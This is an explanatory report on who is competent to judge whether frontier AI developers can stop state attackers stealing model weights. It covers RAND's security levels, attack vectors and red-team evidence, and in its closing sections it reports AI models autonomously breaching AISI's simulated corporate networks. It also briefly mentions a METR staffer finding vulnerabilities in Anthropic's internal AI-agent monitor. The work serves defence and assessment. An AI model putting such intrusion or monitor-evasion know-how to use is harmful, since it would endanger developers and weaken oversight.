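# Who is competent to judge whether frontier AI developers can resist state attackers

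## What has to be judged and who is asking

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Governments, company boards and insurers now want to know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. To find out, they need a security assessor, a person or firm that can judge how well a company's systems resist intrusion and theft. Such assessors are scarce because few outsiders know how intelligence services break into systems. Many people with that knowledge work for secret agencies, the developers, or firms that sell to the developers.

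On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on the five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop criminals and disgruntled employees, but defence against the ordinary work of intelligence agencies begins at level 4. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the newspaper's report.

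The accounts in other outlets report the grade but almost nothing about where it came from. They do not name the assessors or mention who paid them. They also leave out whether the assessors attacked live systems, interviewed staff or only read documents, how much the companies let them see, and whether the same people graded both companies. Readers of this coverage therefore cannot tell whether the 3 is strong evidence, as it would be from a team that had spent months trying to break in, or weak evidence, as it would be from someone who had compared published policies with RAND's list.

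Two former officials commented under their own names. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security practices, said the labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank (World Journal, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA), said the labs could do much more and that somebody should require them to. Neuberger knows the scale, since RAND thanks her among the experts it consulted. But neither woman describes testing anything in the quoted remarks, so these are informed opinions and don't confirm the grade.

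Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments had to keep working together. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI replied that model security is among its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, which use AI. In these reported replies, neither company disputed the grade.

Anthropic had conceded most of the point in August, in an appendix to its 186-page risk report. Its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3 (Anthropic's label, not to be confused with RAND's SL3), aim to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine new zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar of stopping them, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's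 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document.

The part of the admission about Anthropic itself is quite credible, because a company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness. The part about everyone else is less credible, because it is unclear how Anthropic would know the state of Google's defences, and the remark makes its own shortfall look normal. The appendix lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and a cap on how much data can leave the network, but rud.is points out that Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of them without indicating which six. The report also had no outside review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had the power to request one but had not used it.

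Still, the August statement is consistent with the December grade, because ASL-3 and RAND's level 3 cover similar attackers. That agreement would be stronger evidence if it were clear that the unnamed assessors had not relied on what the companies wrote about themselves.

### Why a state would want the weights

RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of all the expensive chips, data and research that went into a model. According to its 2024 study, training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief still needs chips and a description of the model's architecture. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep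 secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from the stolen weights.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes supervision. A developer that sells access to a model can watch what customers do with it, refuse some requests and close accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, for about two weeks. According to rud.is, the company shut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody had reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

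States also have reasons of their own. In the week of the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a serious threat to encryption, though it and other US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A rival intelligence service that obtained such discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory read a great deal of sensitive Western traffic, World Journal reports. There is also a commercial motive. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The accusation is relevant to the August risk report's argument that outright theft becomes the more attractive option as developers check their customers more strictly and make it harder to train a rival model on their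 model's answers. It is not evidence that a government tried to steal weights.

A grade on RAND's scale covers a model's weights but not the methods used to make it. Those methods are in source code, messages and people's heads, and an engineer can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A company could therefore score well for its weights and still let attackers learn how to make its next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since proposed a separate set of five levels for these methods.

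### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the skill, money, staff and access behind an operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system is at SL3 if it can probably thwart an OC3 attacker. The table gives an example of each class of attacker and one measure that RAND lists for the matching security level.

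| Class | Example of the attacker | Level | Example of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist who tries the same trick on thousands of targets | SL1 | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| OC2 | A professional hacker who makes a moderate effort and has no fixed target | SL2 | Weights stay on servers and never sit on a laptop |
| OC3 | A well-known criminal gang, or a disgruntled employee | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
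| OC4 | An intelligence agency on a standard operation, of a kind that top states can run over 100 times a year | SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place that holds the weights |
| OC5 | A leading cyber power on a top-priority operation, with a team dedicated to one target | SL5 | Advanced isolation from other networks |

RAND (2024) acknowledged in the press release for its study that some SL5 measures were not yet feasible at the time. If the December grade is right, both companies are one level short of resisting a routine operation by a capable state, and two levels short of resisting an operation that such a state makes a priority. Anthropic itself aims higher for the industry, since its recommendations to all developers name RAND's SL4, as thezvi observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

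The grade is ambiguous, and anyone who commissions an assessment should settle its meaning in advance. RAND defines a level as security that will probably defeat attackers of a given class. For each level it also gives a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum needed. "At level 3" can therefore mean that an assessor believes a criminal gang would fail, or merely that the company has taken the listed measures. The lists are cumulative, so on the second reading a company that neglected one item from level 1 would be "just below" level 3, however strong its security actually was. RAND warns against relying on the lists in this way, and writes that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It also calls working out which real systems conform to them "challenging and even controversial".

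A single number for a whole company also doesn't show how its defences can vary between settings. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and copies that run on a customer's premises. A thief needs only one that is poorly defended. None of the accounts of the December report mentions which settings the assessors looked at.

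The scale also relies heavily on input from the companies it measures. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies, 4 had previously done so, and 6 were security specialists from national security agencies. That is defensible, since few others knew how these companies run their systems. But it means the usual scale for this question depends on the views of a small group, some of whom have a stake in the result.

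Rosen expects that moving up the scale would slow the work of improving models, because companies would need to cut systems off from outside networks (air-gapping), control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, shows a similar difficulty. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity would be lost. It had left matching physical security for later, and an assessor visiting the prototype would have to notice that gap.

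### Testing models, testing defences and checking paperwork

"Independent evaluation" of a developer can mean any of three jobs, and competence at one is poor evidence of competence at another.

Model evaluators test what an AI model can do and how it behaves. METR, a research organisation that does this work, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. The reviewers had access to non-public material and were willing to disagree with the company, but their task did not require knowing how a foreign intelligence service would get into Anthropic's data centres.

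Security assessors test the defences. Their most direct method is the red-team test, an authorised attack on an organisation's live systems to see whether it succeeds and whether anyone notices. RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for an elite external team, with substantial funding and access to the design and code, to act as both a malicious insider and an outside attacker.

Auditors in the ordinary sense compare a company's policies, records and certificates with a written standard. RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes one such standard, NIST SP 800-171, a set of US government requirements for protecting sensitive information. Auditors can learn from records whether a control has run every day for a year, whereas a red team learns only what happened in one attempt in one month. But documents are easy to produce. METR (2025) released a sample safety and security framework for an imaginary developer,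 drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with example wording and placeholders. The template is helpful, but a company could complete it well and still leave its network open to attackers.

The people who test defences should judge whether a spy could steal the weights, with support from those who check paperwork. In public debate, people keep referring the question to model evaluators instead. The Reuters story about the December grade, for example, quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they can assess the models' capabilities and safety measures. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on such embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. They would help with the question of theft only if some of them knew how to break into a company.

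The border is slightly blurred. Early in 2026, according to rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was real adversarial testing, but it prepared for a misbehaving model inside the company. Doing it well would not show that the same person could imitate an intelligence service with paid agents, years to prepare and a stock of unknown software flaws.

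### Who is asking

| Who asks | What the judgement is for |
|---|---|
| Company boards | Deciding whether the defences are good enough for the models the company trains |
| The White House | Outside auditing under a voluntary accord with leading developers |
| California | Checks by auditors whom the state designates as independent verification organizations (IVOs) |
| New York and Illinois | State legislation on frontier developers |
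| The EU | Supervision of developers' safety and security duties |
| Insurers | Deciding whether to cover a developer, and at what price |

These clients differ in their access to a developer's files and in their knowledge of attackers. A board can order its own staff to open the files. Anthropic, for example, gives its board the unredacted roadmap but removes passages from the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers. An insurer or a state official sees what the company chooses or is obliged to hand over. The specialists who spoke to the Financial Times said that the US government has expertise and classified information about what foreign services can do, and Rosen wants it to share both with the companies. Among the clients in the table, only the White House directs its own intelligence agencies. The others have to find an assessor who already has that knowledge and is free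 to use it for them.

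## What an assessor needs to know about state attackers

Anyone can claim to know state tradecraft, the working methods of an intelligence service, and most clients cannot test the claim. It is easier to test if the client breaks it into parts. RAND's 2024 study is a good place to start because it lists 38 attack vectors (methods that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights) in nine categories. The researchers included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

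Fifteen of the 38 methods are hacking in the everyday sense: running code on someone else's machine, stealing passwords and keys, and defeating or bypassing the login system. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other 18 involve break-ins, eavesdropping, tampering with supplies and recruiting staff. A firm that knows only hacking can therefore judge fewer than half of them.

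The table divides them among six kinds of specialist. The division and the questions are an interpretation, since RAND doesn't assign methods to professions.

| Specialist in | Methods to judge (number) | A question the specialist should be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software intrusion | Running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, defeating or bypassing the login system (15) | If an attacker has several zero-days, what still stands between them and the weights? |
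| Hardware and supply chain | Tampering with equipment, code or services that the company buys (3) | How would the company find out that a chip had arrived already altered? |
| Physical access | Break-ins, planted devices, eavesdropping, reaching isolated networks (10) | What could someone learn from the building next door, or take in an hour alone with the servers? |
| Recruitment of insiders | Bribery, extortion, job applicants sent by a foreign service (5) | Which employees could copy the weights alone, and who would notice if one of them came under pressure? |
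| AI data-centre engineering | Flaws in machine-learning software, copying a model through its answers (5) | Where is every full copy of the weights, and how much data can leave each place? |
| Detection and response | All 38 | How long could an intruder stay inside before anyone noticed? |

These specialists also have to work together, because state attackers can combine methods, a skill that RAND's list leaves out. An intelligence service might, for example, use a recruited contractor to plant a device that exploits a software flaw. Each specialist could find their own area acceptable and the operation would still succeed, so at least one person on the team should have planned or investigated whole operations. RAND's benchmark for SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, accordingly calls for red-teamers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

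Eight of the 38 methods deserve the closest questioning because RAND judged them probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal gangs, but feasible for states. A consultant who has spent a career on ransomware may never have encountered one. RAND says that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain state tools or assume they can't work.

A client can require an assessor to fill in the table before being appointed. For each row, the assessor names a person, describes a relevant case in as much detail as secrecy allows, and lists the methods that nobody on the team can judge. An empty row doesn't have to disqualify a team, but the client should find someone else to assess that part or treat it as unexamined.

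### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

RAND also scored how feasible each method was for each of its five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). An assessor may well cite these scores, so it helps to know where they came from.

The scores are based on the judgement of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. RAND first asked for estimates, then showed the experts draft scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, so the typical score reflects far fewer than 32 opinions. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore used what it calls a "center of mass" of opinion, and it disregarded claims that known cases contradicted.

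A score is the rough likelihood that one operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. A high score is therefore a reason for an assessor to look for a specific defence against the method, but it doesn't show that a well-defended developer would fall to it.

The experts, whom RAND had chosen for their knowledge, mostly agreed about hacking. They disagreed much more about the 18 methods that involve buildings, supplies, eavesdropping and people. Two of the sharpest disputes were about side channels (working out secrets from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions) and whether attackers have zero-days in bulk. They also disagreed more about the two strongest classes, OC4 and OC5, than about the weaker ones. When RAND asked what would stop a state,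 some experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND warned that its scores might be too low. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so even a careful assessor who works only from published cases will underestimate such attackers. Estimates based on cost can also understate their abilities. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

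### What has changed since 2024

RAND has since adapted the list for the theft of algorithmic insights, the methods used to build models. For that study, published in 2026, it consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025 and arrived at 44 attack vectors. Six were new, such as drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and 29 of the 44 now fall in the categories for buildings, supplies, eavesdropping and people. The new scores are for stealing insights, so they don't replace the old ones for stealing weights.

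The experts disagreed again, this time by professional background. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A client's choice between assessors from these backgrounds therefore partly determines the verdict. The group included three specialists in human intelligence (recruiting and exploiting people) and three in hardware, but only one in supply-chain attacks and one in radio attacks.

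The 2024 scores for the weakest attackers have probably aged the most. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants, run between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute. AI made no statistically significant difference to their performance, and they almost never solved the harder tasks. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made cyberattacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An amateur may now be able to do things that RAND once expected only of professionals. This is much weaker evidence about OC5 attackers, who already had the expertise and whose advantages include recruited staff, supplies they have tampered with and access built up over decades.

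### Controls that a penetration tester cannot check

A penetration tester is someone a company pays to break into its own systems. One way to judge how far this skill goes is to look at the defences a tester would face at the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for these defences in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, working with a task force that includes engineers from AI developers, government security specialists and data-centre companies. The standard is preliminary and covers only measures that take years to prepare.

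An ordinary tester could check some of it, such as whether the isolated network has any outside connection or whether a stranger can follow an employee through the double doors, but much of the rest needs other skills.

The rooms that give access to the weights must follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's building rules for rooms where staff handle secrets. The walls must muffle speech, and the rooms can't have windows unless safety codes require them. A spy may be able to reconstruct data from radio signals that escape the server racks, so the racks must weaken those signals to a ten-billionth of their power (100 decibels) across a wide range of frequencies. Someone has to measure this reduction with radio equipment and inspect every opening for power, air and pipes.

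The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility, so an assessor who accepts the certificate without further checks is relying on the company's own judgment. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this kind of certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

The hardware is harder still. AI chips must prove their identity cryptographically, block unapproved code and resist tampering. The draft asks companies to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery, and to inspect critical components with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, because someone who alters a chip during manufacture can build in a back door that bypasses every other protection. Such a chip could look normal to a tester at a keyboard. A hardware specialist would also know the limits of a manufacturer's promises.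 Makers of current commercial chips, for example, don't claim that their protections withstand physical attack.

The draft sets five tiers of vetting for staff. Staff in every tier fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the top two tiers the company also interviews the person and their references. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Sending employees fake emails and counting who clicks doesn't show whether the company would notice a foreign intelligence service befriending one of its engineers over two years. To judge that, someone who has investigated such cases would have to read the vetting files and question the people who run the programme. They may find that the company would miss it, since Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently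 limited and suggest that companies may need the government's help.

### What a clean test shows

If a red team spends three months attacking a developer and makes no progress, the client can't tell from that result alone whether the developer is secure or the team wasn't good enough.

A clean result, meaning that a test team failed to breach a developer, is stronger evidence of security when the team is more capable. In an illustrative group of 200 developers, 100 are secure against a state and are never breached, and 100 are insecure. A team that breaches 90% of insecure developers misses 10, so it produces 110 clean results, 100 of them from secure developers. A clean result from that team raises confidence that a developer is secure from 50% to about 91%. A team that breaches only 20% misses 80 and produces 180 clean results, so a clean result raises confidence only to about 56%.

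In general, if *p* is the starting confidence and *d* is the team's chance of breaching an insecure developer, then

confidence after a clean test = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

A starting confidence of 50% is generous, given the December grades. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) had already estimated that most leading developers were between finishing level 2 and solidly reaching level 3. If the client starts at 10%, a clean result from the strong team raises confidence to about 53%, and one from the weak team raises it to about 12%.

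*d* is the difficult number because it covers developers that a *state* could breach, including those whose only weakness is a tampered chip or an engineer in debt. A team with a superb record against banks may still score badly on it. The team's resources also matter. RAND defines an OC3 operation as comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. An OC4 operation is comparable to 100 people with a year and $10 million, who can also intercept communications and rely on a state for legal cover. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion. A commercial team of ten on a three-month contract therefore resembles a criminal gang more than an intelligence agency, but it can't use blackmail as either of them could.

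Ten clean tests by the weak team would be worth about as much as one by the strong team only if the ten were independent, which is unlikely. If none of the weak team's members understand hardware, they will miss the altered chip all ten times.

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one, because if even a mediocre team reaches the weights, the developer is insecure. Mediocre teams are therefore worth hiring to find faults, as long as nobody treats their failure to find any as proof that the developer is secure.

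A client can also raise *d* without finding better attackers. It can open its design and code to the team, as in RAND's SL3 benchmark. It can also give the team the access that a zero-day or a recruited employee would have provided, such as control of an engineer's computer, and see how far the team gets. The team then needs the skill to exploit that access, but not a secret way of gaining it.

### Judging the strongest attackers from outside

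One could argue that nobody outside the intelligence agencies can judge defence against OC5. By definition, these attackers have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Their operations rarely become public, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether any defence would hinder them. If that is right, an outsider who certifies a developer at level 5 is guessing, and a former insider whose knowledge is a few years old may not be doing much better.

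The objection is strong against anyone who tries to predict what such an attacker will do, but an assessor can often examine what the attacker would have to get through instead. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that everything an outsider can reach will sooner or later turn out to have a flaw. If so, it matters less which flaws a foreign service knows about. The assessor can count the programs, people and cables that touch the weights and ask the company to get rid of most of them, which would remove whole routes at once.

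The clearest example is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the place that holds the weights. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to work even if nobody detects the theft. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes in 2024, and copying two terabytes through a link limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take more than six years. An assessor can do this sum without knowing how the thief got in, but needs to confirm that hardware enforces the limit, that there is no other way out, and that a thief can't shrink the model to a fraction of its size.

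This reply has limits too. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Under the draft standard, transfers above the limit go on encrypted drives that somebody has to carry, so the assessor must still judge people and buildings. An attacker could also alter the device that enforces the cap before it arrives. And a cap doesn't protect algorithmic insights, which may amount to a few lines of code.

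An outside assessor can credibly report that a particular route is open, or that the company has closed it and how, but can't promise that a top-priority operation by a leading state would fail. The routes that depend most on secret knowledge, such as altered chips and recruited staff, need to be assessed by people who have seen how intelligence services use them. Thiergart wants the US intelligence community to help test defences at levels 4 and 5, and argues that level 5, unlike the levels below it, will require industry and government to work together.

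## Where knowledge of state intrusion methods is held

People learn how intelligence services break into systems by carrying out intrusions, investigating them, or building systems that have to withstand them. They learn different things from each kind of work, and hardly anyone has done all three. A client who reads "20 years in national security" on a CV should therefore ask what the person did.

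### People who attack

Signals-intelligence agencies, which collect secrets from communications and computers, and military cyber units have the most direct knowledge of state intrusion methods. In the United States these are the NSA and Cyber Command, and one officer leads both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service*. Britain's GCHQ and Israel's Unit 8200 do similar work. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) indicates the scale, but the figure is not a count of break-ins because the command also defends networks. Private firms may lawfully attack only organisations that have agreed to it, and their staff seldom get this much practice.

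People who have served in cyber units may have done very different work. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a survey by the audit office of the US Congress, divides military cyber work into offence, defence, and running and securing the military's own networks. It calls the last of these "threat agnostic", because staff fix known weaknesses without any particular attacker in mind. A good engineer may do this for 20 years without ever studying a foreign intelligence service. Even the Cyber Mission Force, whose teams carry out Cyber Command's main operations, includes teams that only protect networks. People who work on offence also specialise, so someone who wrote an intrusion tool may never have used it on a target. And they know their own country's methods best, which may differ from those of the Chinese or Russian services that worry developers.

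Exploit developers find software flaws and write code to exploit them, in some cases for governments. They can judge how long a program would withstand a determined attacker. They know less about what the attacker would do after breaking in, since the buyer of an exploit has little reason to tell them.

Commercial red teams are easier to hire, and governments use them too. In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thanks the American security firm for designing and building AISI's simulated networks.

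### People who investigate

Defensive agencies, such as CISA in the US, the NCSC in Britain, ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany, see state intrusions mainly from the victim's side and can compare cases from across a whole country. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its staff have colleagues whose job is to carry out intrusions. ANSSI and the BSI are separate from their countries' foreign intelligence services.

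CISA also attacks organisations with their permission. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes two such tests, which the agency disclosed in August 2026. At both organisations, the red team eventually took over the system that manages accounts and computers. Security staff at one received alerts but largely let the attack continue. Staff at the other stopped the first intrusion, and CISA resumed the test from inside the network. People who have run such tests can judge both a developer's defences and how it responds to an intruder.

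Private incident responders reconstruct how break-ins happened, and threat-intelligence teams follow particular groups for years. Mandiant, one of the best-known firms in this business, belongs to Google, which is also a frontier developer. These specialists know a lot about how states behave inside a company's network. But they see only the intrusions that somebody noticed, so their experience leans towards operations that went wrong for the attacker. This makes them better at judging whether a developer would catch a familiar kind of intruder than whether it would catch the most skilled ones.

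### People who build defences

Security teams at the large cloud companies see attacks on many customers at once. They also control the buildings, servers and logs in many of the data centres that developers use. Few outsiders know as much about checking equipment on delivery or how a very large file might leave a data centre. But these teams would often be assessing their own companies' premises.

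The developers' security staff know where the model weights are, who can access them and which documented controls aren't in place. An outside assessor needs their help. But the staff mostly see attacks on their own employer, and a client can't treat their assessment of their own work as independent.

### How quickly the knowledge ages

Knowledge from an agency goes out of date at different speeds. The periods given here are rough judgements, not measurements.

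Knowledge of particular flaws and attack tools may be of little use after a year or two, because manufacturers fix the flaws and targets replace their equipment. But knowing how an intelligence service chooses a target, how long it will wait and how it combines a recruited employee with a software flaw can stay useful for a decade.

The traces investigators use to identify a particular group can become useless within months if the group learns that someone has published them. The skill of reconstructing an intrusion lasts longer, perhaps five years without practice. The principles of building defences, such as giving few people access and removing unnecessary connections, hardly go out of date, but the details of AI data centres change with each generation of chips.

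AI has probably shortened several of these periods. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Someone who left an agency in 2023 did not work there with models comparable to today's, so a client should ask what that person has done since.

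### How many people are available

The US Department of Defense has no system for counting the people who do its cyber work, so GAO asked the department's organisations. GAO counted 60,763 military and civilian staff at the end of 2024, but many of them run networks. The Cyber Mission Force is a better starting point for estimating how many people know state intrusion methods. GAO's figures for the four services that supply it add up to 5,113 people.

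The table uses that count to make an illustrative estimate of how many people could assess a developer's resistance to state hacking. Only the first row comes from a published count, and everything else is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the Cyber Mission Force | None (GAO's count) | 5,113 |
| Those who have planned, run or investigated a serious intrusion | 10% | 511 |
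| People with the same skill who left in the past five years | 30 for every 100 still serving | 153 |
| Those willing to assess a developer and free of ties to one | 10% | 15 |
| Total after adding the NSA, other agencies, allied countries and private firms | 10 times as many | 153 |

The 10% for skill is low because the force includes support teams and the US military has had trouble training enough specialists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Says Military Can Make Cyber Ops More Efficient* mentions a shortage of skilled personnel and inconsistent training. In FDD's *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), Mark Montgomery describes "12 years of force generation struggle", meaning difficulty producing trained units. FDD is a think tank that has long campaigned for a separate cyber force, so it has a reason to stress the current force's failings.

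The departure figure corresponds to about 6% leaving each year. The 10% willingness figure allows for people who are still bound by secrecy, prefer better-paid work or have joined a developer. Thiergart has urged specialists to join the developers' security teams. This may be good for security, but it leaves fewer independent assessors. The multiplier of 10 is the weakest assumption because no headcount supports it.

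The result is about 150 people. Because the estimate is a product, changing any one of the four assumptions by a factor of three moves it to about 50 or about 460. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the answer would be 2 or about 12,000, but unrelated errors tend to partly cancel. If the errors are unrelated and each assumption has a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of three, the total has roughly a 90% chance of being right to within a factor of 3^√4 = 9, which gives a range of 17 to 1,400.

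The starting count affects the estimate much less. ExecutiveGov reported an older plan for the Cyber Mission Force to have 6,200 people by September 2018. Using that number would raise the estimate by only a fifth.

Participation in earlier projects is a rough guide to how many people are qualified, though neither of the two projects described here tried to count them all. RAND's 2024 study drew on six specialists from national security agencies. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard had about 40 members in May 2025, according to Thiergart. Some of the people involved in these projects work for developers.

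If an assessment needs five such people, 150 could staff 30 teams at once, but 17 could staff only three. The teams would also need people to judge altered chips and the recruitment of insiders, which the estimate doesn't cover. A client may gain more from borrowing serving staff than from searching for retired ones, because on the same assumptions the Cyber Mission Force alone has 511 people with the skill, more than three times as many as have recently left it.

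### The cuts at CISA

CISA would be an obvious source of assessors for American clients outside the intelligence agencies, but it has become much smaller. By June 2025 more than a third of its staff had left, including more than a dozen senior leaders, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). Much of its work with industry had also stopped after the Homeland Security Secretary ended an important partnership council. That October the Department of Homeland Security laid off about 176 more people. According to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025), that would be 7% of CISA's workforce as of May if all of them worked there.

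Cybersecurity Dive reports that at least 998 CISA employees had resigned, lost their jobs or transferred by early 2026, though the agency's head said "we have the staff that we need". The White House's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more posts. By May, however, the acting director had told employees that CISA planned to hire, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). In an August letter, the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asked GAO to look into the cuts.

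Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* reports that the cuts at the agency included members of the red team, whose skills are the closest match for assessing a developer. The headcount alone doesn't show how many such people the agency lost. Its smaller staff also has more work, because the agency is building a classified system to decide which AI models deserve government scrutiny.

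In the short term, the departures may even have helped private clients. If 10% of the 998 have the right skill and 10% of those are willing and able to take the work, the cuts made about ten assessors available. But an agency trains new people and learns from each year's intrusions, and ten consultants working separately can't replace that.

### Whether AI systems can fill the gap

AI models can now do part of an attacker's job. AISI measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

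In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. By May it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, Help Net Security reports.

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps and deliberately left no route to the target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately managed Windows networks with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that blocks attacks on individual machines. The models started without a login and had to recover a scrambled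 version of the research administrator's password.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the range, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

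At those prices, an assessor could repeat an attack after every major change to a developer's network, which no client could afford to have a human team do. The models may also find things that people miss. The NCSC had reviewed the range's design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet for this. However, the comparison favours the models, because they attacked a running network while the reviewers examined a design. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more initial access than it intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

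Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in other ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection for passwords, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better tools or human guidance could improve them.

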